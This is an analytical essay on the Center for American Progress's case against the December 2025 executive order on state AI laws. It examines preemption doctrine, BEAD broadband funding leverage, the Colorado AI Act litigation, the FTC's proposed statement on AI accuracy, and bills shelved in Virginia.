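# The Center for American Progress's Opposition to the December 2025 Executive Order on State AI Laws

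## What did the order do, and what had CAP argued before it?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. It instructs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some federal money from states that have them. The Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive think tank in Washington, called the order unconstitutional and urged states to sue and to keep passing AI laws. Adam Conner, CAP's vice president for technology policy, wrote its response, *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*. He was building on his work with Nicole Alvarez, a senior policy analyst at CAP, with whom he had spent much of 2025 criticizing attempts in Congress to block state AI laws by statute.

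The dispute is about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a state law that conflicts with a valid federal one gives way. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes two ways this happens. A federal statute or regulation may expressly override state law, or a court may infer the override because federal rules already fill the whole field (as in nuclear safety), because nobody could comply with both sets of rules, or because the state law obstructs a federal goal. In both cases, courts mainly consider what Congress intended.

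An executive order is a written instruction from the President, mostly to the President's own officials. As Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, it has legal force only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and a later president can generally revoke it. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Bullock (2025) explains that the December order therefore does not and could not preempt any state AI law, nor does it purport to. It directs officials to work on making preemption easier later, or on making state laws more costly to keep. Conner's response opens by accusing Trump of seeking to "nullify" state laws, but Conner later concedes that the order does not technically assert a blanket negation of them.

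### What the order requires

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, Trump gives three reasons for acting. He says that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which start-ups in particular struggle to comply with, that state laws increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias within models", and that some states regulate beyond their own borders, impinging on interstate commerce. His example of bias is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, the only state law the order singles out. The act requires companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and Trump says it may force models to "produce false results". The long-term remedy is a "minimally burdensome national standard" made with Congress. Until that exists, federal officials are to "check the most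 onerous and excessive laws". Conner answers the patchwork argument by saying that few AI laws are in force, however many bills there are.

The working parts of the order are sections 3 to 8, and most of them carry a deadline.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish the onerous laws list | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
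| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice on broadband funds | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the onerous laws list appears |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on deceptive practices | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
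| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a recommendation for legislation | None |

The AI Litigation Task Force is a Justice Department unit whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. The department established the unit on 9 January and, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), was the only agency to meet its deadline.

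The list of onerous laws matters because other steps depend on it. It can supply the task force with targets, it determines which states lose broadband money, and it starts the clock for the FCC's proceeding, so a late list delays that proceeding. At a minimum, the Secretary of Commerce must name laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The Secretary may also name state laws that promote innovation.

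The broadband money belongs to the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program, which Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure act to bring high-speed internet to the whole country. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs the program. In its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) of 6 June, NTIA rewrote the conditions that each state's final proposal has to meet and withdrew its approval for everything states had planned to spend on purposes other than building networks. Bullock reports an estimate of more than $21 billion for these non-deployment funds. Section 5(a) makes a state on the onerous laws list ineligible for them "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and how much the law allows is in dispute.

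Section 5(b) goes further and requires every agency to consider whether it can attach conditions to its discretionary grants, meaning those it has some freedom to award or withhold. Under these conditions, a state without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already had one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

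The order uses the FCC and FTC to seek grounds for preemption in existing federal law. The FCC, which regulates telecommunications, must consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. The FTC, the consumer protection agency, must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law. The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers when it makes the company alter a model's truthful output. Section 8 calls for a draft of the national framework that Congress had not passed. That draft must leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, but these exceptions apply only to the recommendation.

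### The budget bill and CAP's first analyses

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had twice declined to act. The first attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into its budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Republicans were passing the bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a moratorium on state AI laws is not an obvious budget measure. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, placed the moratorium inside the statute that governs BEAD and added $500 million of new money. The committee's Republicans described the moratorium as a condition of funding.

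Alvarez disagreed. *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients*, which CAP published on 13 June, showed that the ban was in its own subsection, which did not mention money. It forbade every "eligible entity", meaning every state, to enforce AI regulation for ten years. Other subsections allowed the Commerce Department to withhold or take back BEAD funds from a state that disobeyed, but a state could not escape the ban by turning the money down. Alvarez also expected the Byrd rule to exclude the ban, and thought that even a version truly conditional on funding would probably fail.

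That forecast was about half right. On 25 June Cruz released a new text with a "temporary pause" tied more closely to BEAD, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such questions, cleared it. A day later, according to a Bloomberg report cited by CAP, the parliamentarian reconsidered and told Cruz to rewrite it.

*The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), Conner and Alvarez's analysis for CAP, argues that the new wording could apply to all $42.45 billion in BEAD funding. Cruz had told reporters that only states seeking a share of the extra $500 million would have to pause their laws. But the funding bar applied to amounts made available under "this section", which was the section that established the entire programme. It also covered "expenditures" and payments to subgrantees, the firms that lay the cables, so a state that already had an allocation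 could still be barred from spending it. States would have had to certify compliance in their regular BEAD reports even if they wanted none of the new funds. If NTIA rejected a certificate, the state would have to stop spending, and the agency could cancel the award.

Conner and Alvarez thought NTIA was more likely to withhold funds than to take them back. The agency had committed the original funds to the states but still held most of the money, because each state needed approval of its final proposal. NTIA could delay that approval until the state gave up its AI laws. Conner and Alvarez also cited a tweet in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which seems inconsistent with a voluntary programme.

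CAP itself said that the Senate's next draft, on 27 June, addressed nearly every problem CAP had raised. The ambiguity was therefore probably real, but the quick fix doesn't prove that anyone had meant to exploit it. Bullock reads the final drafts as putting at risk only the BEAD money of states that accepted part of the $500 million.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against, as CFO Dive reported. Cruz had agreed a five-year compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she then turned against it and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's office counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general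 among the opponents outside the Senate, along with groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to CAP.

Alvarez, who had reason to welcome the Senate vote, wrote a few months later that the provision failed because of how its drafters had changed it to fit the reconciliation rules, not because almost every senator opposed a ban.

### The defence bill and Alvarez's November report

The second attempt came in November. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, pressed for a preemption provision in the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. On 2 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), Scalise conceded that the bill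 "wasn't the best place" for the provision. The final text left it out.

Alvarez's longest treatment of the subject, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, appeared while that push was under way. It distinguishes preemption from a moratorium, which the public argument tended to conflate. Preemption replaces a state rule with a federal one, while a moratorium suspends the state rule and need not replace it. Alvarez does not oppose preemption as such. Alvarez praises the Clean Air Act, which sets minimum federal standards and lets states set stricter ones, and accepts the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a narrow and clear example. The summer's moratorium would have reached as far as broad preemption without providing any federal protection in return.

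Most of the report is about why such a ban is hard to write. The 2025 texts blocked state laws that "regulate" AI and spared those that "facilitate" it, so someone would have had to classify every state law as one or the other. Their definitions of an AI system were loose enough to cover almost any computational tool. Cruz's version dropped the House's exemption for criminal law, so it might have stopped Utah from enforcing its ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

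Alvarez's point about enforcement bears most on what happened next. Alvarez argues that states would face years of litigation if private companies could sue under a moratorium. If only the federal government could enforce it, states would have to guess what officials would tolerate, and would end up asking before they legislate. Alvarez calls this "a de facto preclearance system", and a change of administration could alter its terms overnight.

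The report is weaker on the origins of the patchwork of state laws. Alvarez blames the industry, which fought federal privacy bills that would have given it uniform rules. That partly explains why the country has no federal privacy law, but it explains less well why states are writing laws about AI. Alvarez does concede that smaller firms' worries about the cost of complying with many state laws "may not be baseless".

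### From the leaked draft to the signed order

The White House had prepared its alternative before the attempt to use the defence bill failed. On 19 November reporters obtained a draft order under the blunter title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy"; Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) was among the first accounts. The draft's fate was unclear for two weeks, until Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported, citing three sources, that it was again under consideration now that the defence bill was no longer an option. Trump signed the final version six days later.

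Bullock found the two versions virtually identical in substance. A transcription of the draft on the forum LessWrong, *Rumored Trump EO*, shows what the White House changed. It removed a complaint about "over 1,000 AI bills" and an attack on a second state law, California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices. It also removed claims that the fear of catastrophic risk behind that law was "purely speculative" and that a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" was to blame for such legislation. Bullock took the omission of SB 53 as a sign that federal action against it had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

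The operative sections also changed. The draft told the task force to challenge "State AI laws" in general, while the signed order limits it to laws inconsistent with the order's policy. That policy is a single sentence in favour of minimal burdens, so the limit narrows the task force's mandate very little. The signed order also requires agencies to consult Sacks when reviewing their grants, and it adds the section 8 exceptions for child safety and other areas.

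### What CAP carried over

Conner's response reuses much of this earlier work. His central complaint is still that the federal government proposes to remove state protections without supplying federal ones. Conner calls the order the third attempt to do this and the "most legally dubious effort yet", and again says that AI companies and their trade groups are behind it. He mostly leaves out the detailed objections to drafting, and the Byrd rule does not apply to an executive order. He could have made a stronger complaint about loose definitions, since the order never defines a "State AI law", but he remarks only that the Secretary of Commerce and other officials will decide which laws count as onerous.

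Alvarez's warning about preclearance fits the order better than it fit the moratorium. Under the order, only federal officials act, by a standard they set themselves, and a state cannot know in advance whether its law will end up on the list. Conner argues that the order works mainly by threat, deterring states from passing or enforcing laws, which is the same mechanism, though Conner does not call it preclearance.

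CAP's argument about BEAD changed the most. In June it rested on the text of a bill. The order's text covers only non-deployment funds, and Conner accepts that it excludes the construction money, which is much better protected. The argument now relied on the leverage that Conner and Alvarez had described in the summer. When Conner wrote, 24 states and territories were still waiting for approval of their final proposals, and the Secretary who oversees BEAD would also be drawing up the list of onerous laws. Conner told those states to be vigilant but offered no evidence that the department planned to hold up approvals over AI laws.

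## Is the order unlawful, as CAP argues?

Conner argued on behalf of the Center for American Progress that a president who sets out to nullify state AI laws is taking a power that the office lacks under the Constitution. By Conner's reasoning, Congress makes the nation's laws, the President must execute them faithfully, and only Congress can pass a law that preempts state law. No national framework for AI exists, and creating one is a job for Congress.

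Most of this is right, though a federal agency can preempt state law by regulation if Congress has authorized it. The conclusion is the weak point because, as Conner concedes, the order itself negates no state law. When the task force sues, it is only making a request to a judge, and if the judge refuses, the state law stands.

The natural precedent for CAP's view is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), which Conner does not cite. President Truman had ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held that he could not do so without Congress. But Truman's order took control of the mills, whereas Trump's order did not itself invalidate any state AI law.

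Conner tends to conflate the claim that the order is void with the claim that officials may break the law in carrying it out. A court seems unlikely to hold the whole order void, since most of it instructs officials to study, consult and sue. Officials may well break the law if they impose grant conditions that Congress never authorized, but CAP would have to show that for each action. The charge is very weak against the task force, because suing a state on a bad legal theory is not unconstitutional, even though the Justice Department would probably lose. Conner himself calls the order "unconstitutional" in his first paragraph but "likely unconstitutional" further down.

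Defenders of the order can point to its text, in which Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money only as far as federal law allows and told officials to carry out the whole order consistently with applicable law. They can also say that the federal government has the right to ask a court whether a state law is constitutional. When the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was joining a lawsuit against Colorado, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that success in the AI race would depend on "removing barriers to innovation and adoption across sectors".

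The cost of complying with many different state laws is also a serious point. A small company that sells one hiring tool in twenty states may have to follow twenty sets of definitions and notices. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026) describes an August court filing in which the department cited Trump's orders in support of one national standard rather than "50 discordant state ones". But this is a reason for Congress to pass a law, and it doesn't give the President a power that Congress has withheld. An instruction to obey the law also does little to protect a state if an agency misreads the law and withholds the state's money in the meantime.

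### The commerce clause argument

The order's first ground for the task force to sue is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Conner traces this to an argument that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, published in September 2025, and Bullock presumes the same origin. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it unduly, even where Congress has not legislated. This doctrine, known as the dormant commerce clause, appeals to opponents of state AI laws because it would let a judge strike down a state law without any federal AI law to replace it.

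*Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) is one of the two Supreme Court cases that matter most here. Arizona required growers to pack their Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. The only benefit it could claim was protecting and promoting its own growers, and the Court struck the requirement down. When a law affects interstate commerce only incidentally, the Court asks whether the burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

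*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) gave challengers less support. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was, and nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. The producers did not argue that the law favoured Californian farms, and they lost. Bullock takes the main point of Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion to be that a state law is generally safe unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state businesses. Gorsuch wrote that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". Bullock's reading is slightly too generous to the states. Gorsuch did not have a majority for the view that judges should not weigh costs against benefits in a case like this, and most of the justices still allowed challenges under *Pike* to laws that do not discriminate.

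New York's RAISE Act, a state AI transparency law that Bullock groups with California's SB 53, would count as discriminatory only if it favoured New York companies over others. Bullock notes that even supporters of the commerce clause argument usually admit that the laws they dislike do not discriminate. So they rely on *Pike*. Andreessen Horowitz argues that the large safety benefits claimed for such laws are unlikely to materialise, which would leave little to justify the burden on interstate commerce.

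Bullock answers that this is a disagreement about policy, and that New York's legislature voted overwhelmingly the other way. The Court in *Pike* also described safety as a field "where the propriety of local regulation has long been recognized". The burden looks small, at least for SB 53, because every leading developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocols the law requires. A court could therefore call the burden clearly excessive only if it thought the benefits were very small.

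Transparency laws are easier to defend than some other state AI laws, though. A state that made companies redesign a model just for its own residents would impose a heavier burden, and one that exempted its own developers would probably lose outright in court. The problem the order describes is also mostly the combined burden of many laws, which a judge reviewing one state's law is badly placed to fix.

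LawAI's assessment of the commerce clause argument softened slightly between the leaked draft and the signed order. In November, LawAI called the argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws named in the draft, and Conner quotes this stronger version. In December, Bullock called it "legally dubious" as applied to the laws that advocates of preemption cite most often. Bullock mentions further research in between but does not explain the change in wording. Both times, LawAI said the argument was unlikely to succeed in court, though Bullock added in December that the task force might well use it to defeat some state law, just not one of the best-known ones.

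Courts have had little chance to decide who is right. In one early test, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the district court refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued, and that xAI appealed. The refusal does not settle the commerce clause question.

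### What happened in Colorado

xAI's next target was the Colorado AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), which reproduces the docket, counts six constitutional claims, drawing on the First Amendment, the commerce clause, due process and equal protection. xAI's main complaint was that the act would force developers to give up objectivity and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice.

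The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. The department relied only on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, not on the commerce clause. It objected that the act made companies prevent disparate impact, meaning outcomes that differ by race or sex, even if nobody intended it. The department argued that companies would respond by adjusting their systems according to demographic group, and that this would itself be discrimination. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

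The docket suggests one reason for this choice. Domenico relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once the Attorney General certifies that it is of general public importance. The department therefore had good reason to plead equal protection if it wanted to be sure of joining the case. It may also have doubted the commerce clause theory, but nothing it filed shows that. Either way, the government's first move against a state AI law rested on an act of Congress and could have been made without Trump's order. That is awkward for CAP's claim that the President was seizing a power he did not have.

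On 27 April a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, halted enforcement of the act. All the parties had agreed to the halt, and Chung granted it to save them the cost of litigation, so it was not a federal victory on the law. Weiser may not even investigate conduct that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its rules. The halt also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session.

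Colorado was already working on a replacement when xAI sued. A state working group had proposed a much narrower law on 17 March, three weeks earlier, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). Lawmakers introduced the bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that the new law repeals and reenacts the 2024 act with new requirements. Developers must give documentation to businesses that use their tools for important decisions about people, and those businesses must notify consumers and give them more information after an adverse outcome. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes the change as replacing a broad anti-discrimination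 framework with narrower transparency duties. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and for its first three years the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before acting.

The order deserves little credit for the repeal. Polis, a Democrat, had signed the original act but also criticized it, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that he had publicly backed the ten-year moratorium in Congress. Bullock had predicted in December that a federal attack on this law might meet little opposition in Colorado.

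No court has ruled on whether either version of the law is constitutional. As of 16 November 2026, the docket contained no injunction motion from xAI and no substantive entries after Chung's order. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August, and xAI's deadline depends on the final rules. EPIC thinks the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it drops many of the provisions at issue. McDermott expects both xAI and the department to challenge the new law too. Conner's prediction that lawsuits would take "months, or even years" looks right so far. LawAI's prediction about the commerce clause remains untested in this case.

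In June an Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), reported that the White House had given no indication of enforcing the order by going to court against a state's AI law. This seems to overlook the Colorado case, which Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) had described seven weeks earlier as the department's first intervention against state AI regulation. The AP story does not mention the case, so any explanation is a guess, but the most likely one is that the department had joined a company's suit and had not brought its own. The department's announcement mentioned neither the order nor the task force, although Shumate did repeat the order's phrase about forcing AI models to "produce false results". By June, Colorado had also repealed the law and the case was on hold. The AP's statement is defensible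 if it refers only to suits the government started, but wrong if it includes suits the government joined. The task force does not appear to have started a suit since.

### The FTC, the FCC and "truthful outputs"

Bullock expected the task force to find few existing federal regulations that preempt state AI laws. A company facing high costs could already have sued on that ground, and Bullock knew of no such suit against the most notable state laws. The order therefore asks the FTC and the FCC to supply new grounds for preemption.

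The FTC missed its March deadline for issuing a statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". It released a draft on 1 July (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The official record lists the draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), as a proposed statement with no effective date, open for comment until 31 July. No final version appears to have followed.

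Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the commission's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers. A company that secretly steers those answers towards an ideological goal deceives its customers, which violates section 5 of the FTC Act even if a state required the steering. Ordinary errors do not count as deception. The commission admits that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but argues that a state law requiring companies to deceive conflicts with the act and is therefore preempted.

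The theory is weak at that last step, because a company can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what its model is designed to do. The FTC accepts this, as long as the disclosure is prominent and not "buried in terms of service". If disclosure prevents the deception, a company can usually obey both the state and the FTC. The International Center for Law & Economics said in its comments to the commission that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with both.

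Bullock had made a related objection before the draft existed, despite calling Colorado's original act "a pretty bad law". The act required reasonable care against *unlawful* discrimination, so it could require a false answer only if some other valid law already did. Bullock also found no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law, and points out that a policy statement usually cannot preempt anything by itself. Courts and companies might still rely on it.

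Arnold & Porter sketches the FTC's best reply, which is that a state law can be preempted if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even if a company could obey both. The commission might argue that fear of liability pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This is more plausible than a direct conflict, but the FTC would need evidence that developers do this, and a court would have to accept a very broad idea of deception. The statement also raises a free speech problem. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

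Colorado is again the main example. In its press release, the FTC (2026) said the state's AI Act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the Act. That is a fair criticism of the press release, but the statement itself also discusses the replacement law. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC says the new law raises similar concerns because it might still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

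The FCC has an even weaker legal basis for preempting state AI laws. Congress gave it authority over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock adds that the Supreme Court has become much less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. Lawrence Spiwak strongly supports preemption, but in a paper that Bullock quotes, he concluded that using the Communications Act for this purpose would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility". If the FCC adopted a disclosure standard that displaced state laws, CAP's argument that only Congress can authorize preemption would apply directly to that standard.

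## How does the order put pressure on states, and which laws does it spare?

Conner thinks the order's main power is to deter states from passing laws, which even a weak lawsuit can do. A state that expects to win in court still has to pay for the case and wait for a ruling, and a state that loses a grant has to manage without the money while it sues. Conner suspects that imposing these burdens was part of the order's purpose, perhaps the main part. The chance that officials might act on the threat can deter a legislator with a modest chatbot bill, even one who doubts that the threat is lawful.

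A fall in the number of state AI laws would be weak evidence that the order had deterred states, since most bills fail anyway. It would be stronger evidence if lawmakers said openly that they had dropped bills because of the order, or if the states with the most federal money at stake passed the fewest laws. Lawmakers in Virginia said they had dropped bills for this reason, but comparisons between states provide much weaker evidence.

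### Bills that died in Virginia

Cardinal News (2026) reported that Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the technology committee in Virginia's House of Delegates, set three conditions for AI bills in the 2026 session. A bill could not conflict with the state's data protection law or jeopardize Virginia's BEAD money, and the budget had to cover any cost. At a hearing on 23 February, he put the BEAD money at more than $800 million. Three days earlier, WMRA's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) had quoted him as saying that $300 million was "on the hook".

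The committee put off several bills until the next year. One would have restricted companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, and a similar Republican bill dealt only with their use by minors. Another would have stopped health insurers from relying on AI alone to decide claims. Hayes also asked for his own bill against ticket-buying bots to be struck. According to WVTF (2026), he turned another, on certifying trustworthy AI providers, into a study.

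Saddam Salim, the Democratic senator behind the insurance bill, called the order a "smoke screen" for lawmakers who were moving too slowly. He doubted that his bill would have cost Virginia anything, and said the state could have sued if it had. Salim may be right that some of his colleagues used the threat from Washington as an excuse to shelve bills, but Hayes seems to have taken it seriously, since he gave up his own bill.

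Hayes told Radio IQ that assessing the risk to BEAD had been a collaborative effort that included Governor Abigail Spanberger's office. They were vetting bills against an onerous laws list that nobody had seen. This is very close to the "preclearance" that Alvarez had warned about, except that the state, rather than the federal government, was doing the vetting.

Virginia looks like an exception, though. Pluribus News (2026) found that fear of losing broadband money had killed some AI bills, but largely in that state. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) described bills stuck in the Florida House, whose speaker, Danny Perez, had said he would rather let federal regulators lead. That may reflect agreement with the White House rather than fear of it.

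Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, saw no simple pattern by party or by BEAD funding in which states had passed AI laws. States that had passed one by 1 July had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, and those that had not had $921 million. The gap fits CAP's argument but is weak evidence for it. Brennen expected California to pass an AI law later in the year, which would change the averages to about $780 million for states with a law and $874 million for those without (the article swaps these two figures). Texas, which has the largest allocation, holds no regular legislative session in even-numbered years. The averages also cover all BEAD money, and the order does not threaten most of it equally in every state.

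### Could the government lawfully withhold the money?

The order threatens two sources of funding. One is BEAD, where it threatens only the non-deployment funds, which Congress allowed states to spend on work such as mapping broadband coverage, wiring apartment buildings and helping people get online. Conner distinguishes these from the deployment funds, which pay for networks. The statute requires the deployment funds, and the government has already legally committed them to the states.

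The other source of funding, discretionary grants, could be far larger. Bullock estimates that federal grants to state and local governments total about a trillion dollars a year, and that more than a quarter of this is discretionary. He expects most of that money to be safe, because Congress did not anticipate agencies withholding it over AI laws. But some grant statutes give agencies so much freedom that they may be able to refuse a state for almost any reason.

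Conner predicts that states would sue at once if they lost money, but says little about why they should win. Bullock's simplest argument for the states is that Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money among them and did not authorize NTIA to withhold a state's share to advance an unrelated policy. Trump argues in the Federal Register text that a fragmented set of AI laws threatens broadband projects and the AI applications that rely on fast networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and it is difficult to see how a law that makes AI companies publish safety plans would block a broadband project.

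States could also rely on the Constitution's Spending Clause. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to federal grants, but the conditions must be clear to states when they accept the money, relate to the grant's purpose, and not be coercive. When NTIA allocated the BEAD money in 2023, states had no warning that their AI laws would affect their funding. Bullock thinks the plan is arguably coercive too. That argument seems weaker, since even $800 million is a small part of Virginia's budget.

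A recent precedent favours the states. In 2025 the Department of Transportation required all its grant recipients to cooperate in enforcing federal immigration law, in response to a presidential order about "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit such cooperation. Several states sued, and in November 2025 the federal district court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause. Bullock cautioned that a higher court might not uphold the decision.

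States would have a harder time challenging NTIA's decisions on BEAD, because Congress limited court review of them. The BEAD statute exempts those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts strike down arbitrary agency action. In suits under the BEAD statute itself, courts can overturn NTIA's decisions essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid this limit by arguing that NTIA had acted outside the statute altogether. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but Bullock describes the exception as narrow.

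Bullock says "no one knows for sure" whether the government can withhold BEAD money, though he gives the states at least a decent chance of winning. CAP's argument is stronger here than its argument against the task force, because withholding the money would use a power that Congress may not have granted. But Conner still sounds more confident than CAP has reason to be. Even a state that eventually won could have spent years without the money, which is Conner's point about threats.

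### The missing list and the delayed money

Nearly nine months after the deadline, the Commerce Department does not appear to have published the onerous laws list. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the department had neither completed nor announced it, and in June the Washington Legal Foundation wrote that it was still missing. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, an entry on a collaborative website, is almost certainly wrong in claiming that the department published the list on 11 March and named the Colorado AI Act and California's SB 53 as onerous. The claim may have come from previews such as Bloomberg Government's report that morning that the list was due the same day.

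The policy notice on BEAD has not been issued either. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) describes repeated delays in guidance on the non-deployment funds. NTIA was expected to release the AI notice and general spending guidance in March, but days before the deadline it said it needed more time to review public comments. In April the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators to expect a plan within two months. In June Arielle Roth, who runs NTIA, promised the guidance "this summer".

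In September NTIA instead announced another round of grants to build networks for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that further guidance on non-deployment funds would have to wait. Six senators from both parties, including Susan Collins of Maine and Mark Warner of Virginia, then wrote to ask for the guidance. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting for it on 30 September. By 12 November, states had received lists of places that might qualify for the new round and had about three months to settle challenges to them (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). NTIA does not appear to have issued the AI notice since.

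Up to $21 billion is held up, but the delay affects every state, whether or not it has an AI law. NTIA had already withdrawn its approval for these uses of the money in June 2025, six months before Trump signed the order, so the delay should not be counted as punishment for AI legislation. In a June Associated Press report, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, Levy (2026) found no indication that the administration had withheld money over AI laws, and no case seems to have come to light since.

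The delay does let the administration maintain the threat while giving up very little. As long as NTIA withholds no funding because of an AI law, no state can show that the order caused it a loss, and no judge has to decide whether such a penalty would be legal. Meanwhile, lawmakers have to guess whether an AI law will cost their state funding. Officials may have planned this, but missed deadlines across the whole programme are at least as strong a sign that the agency is slow.

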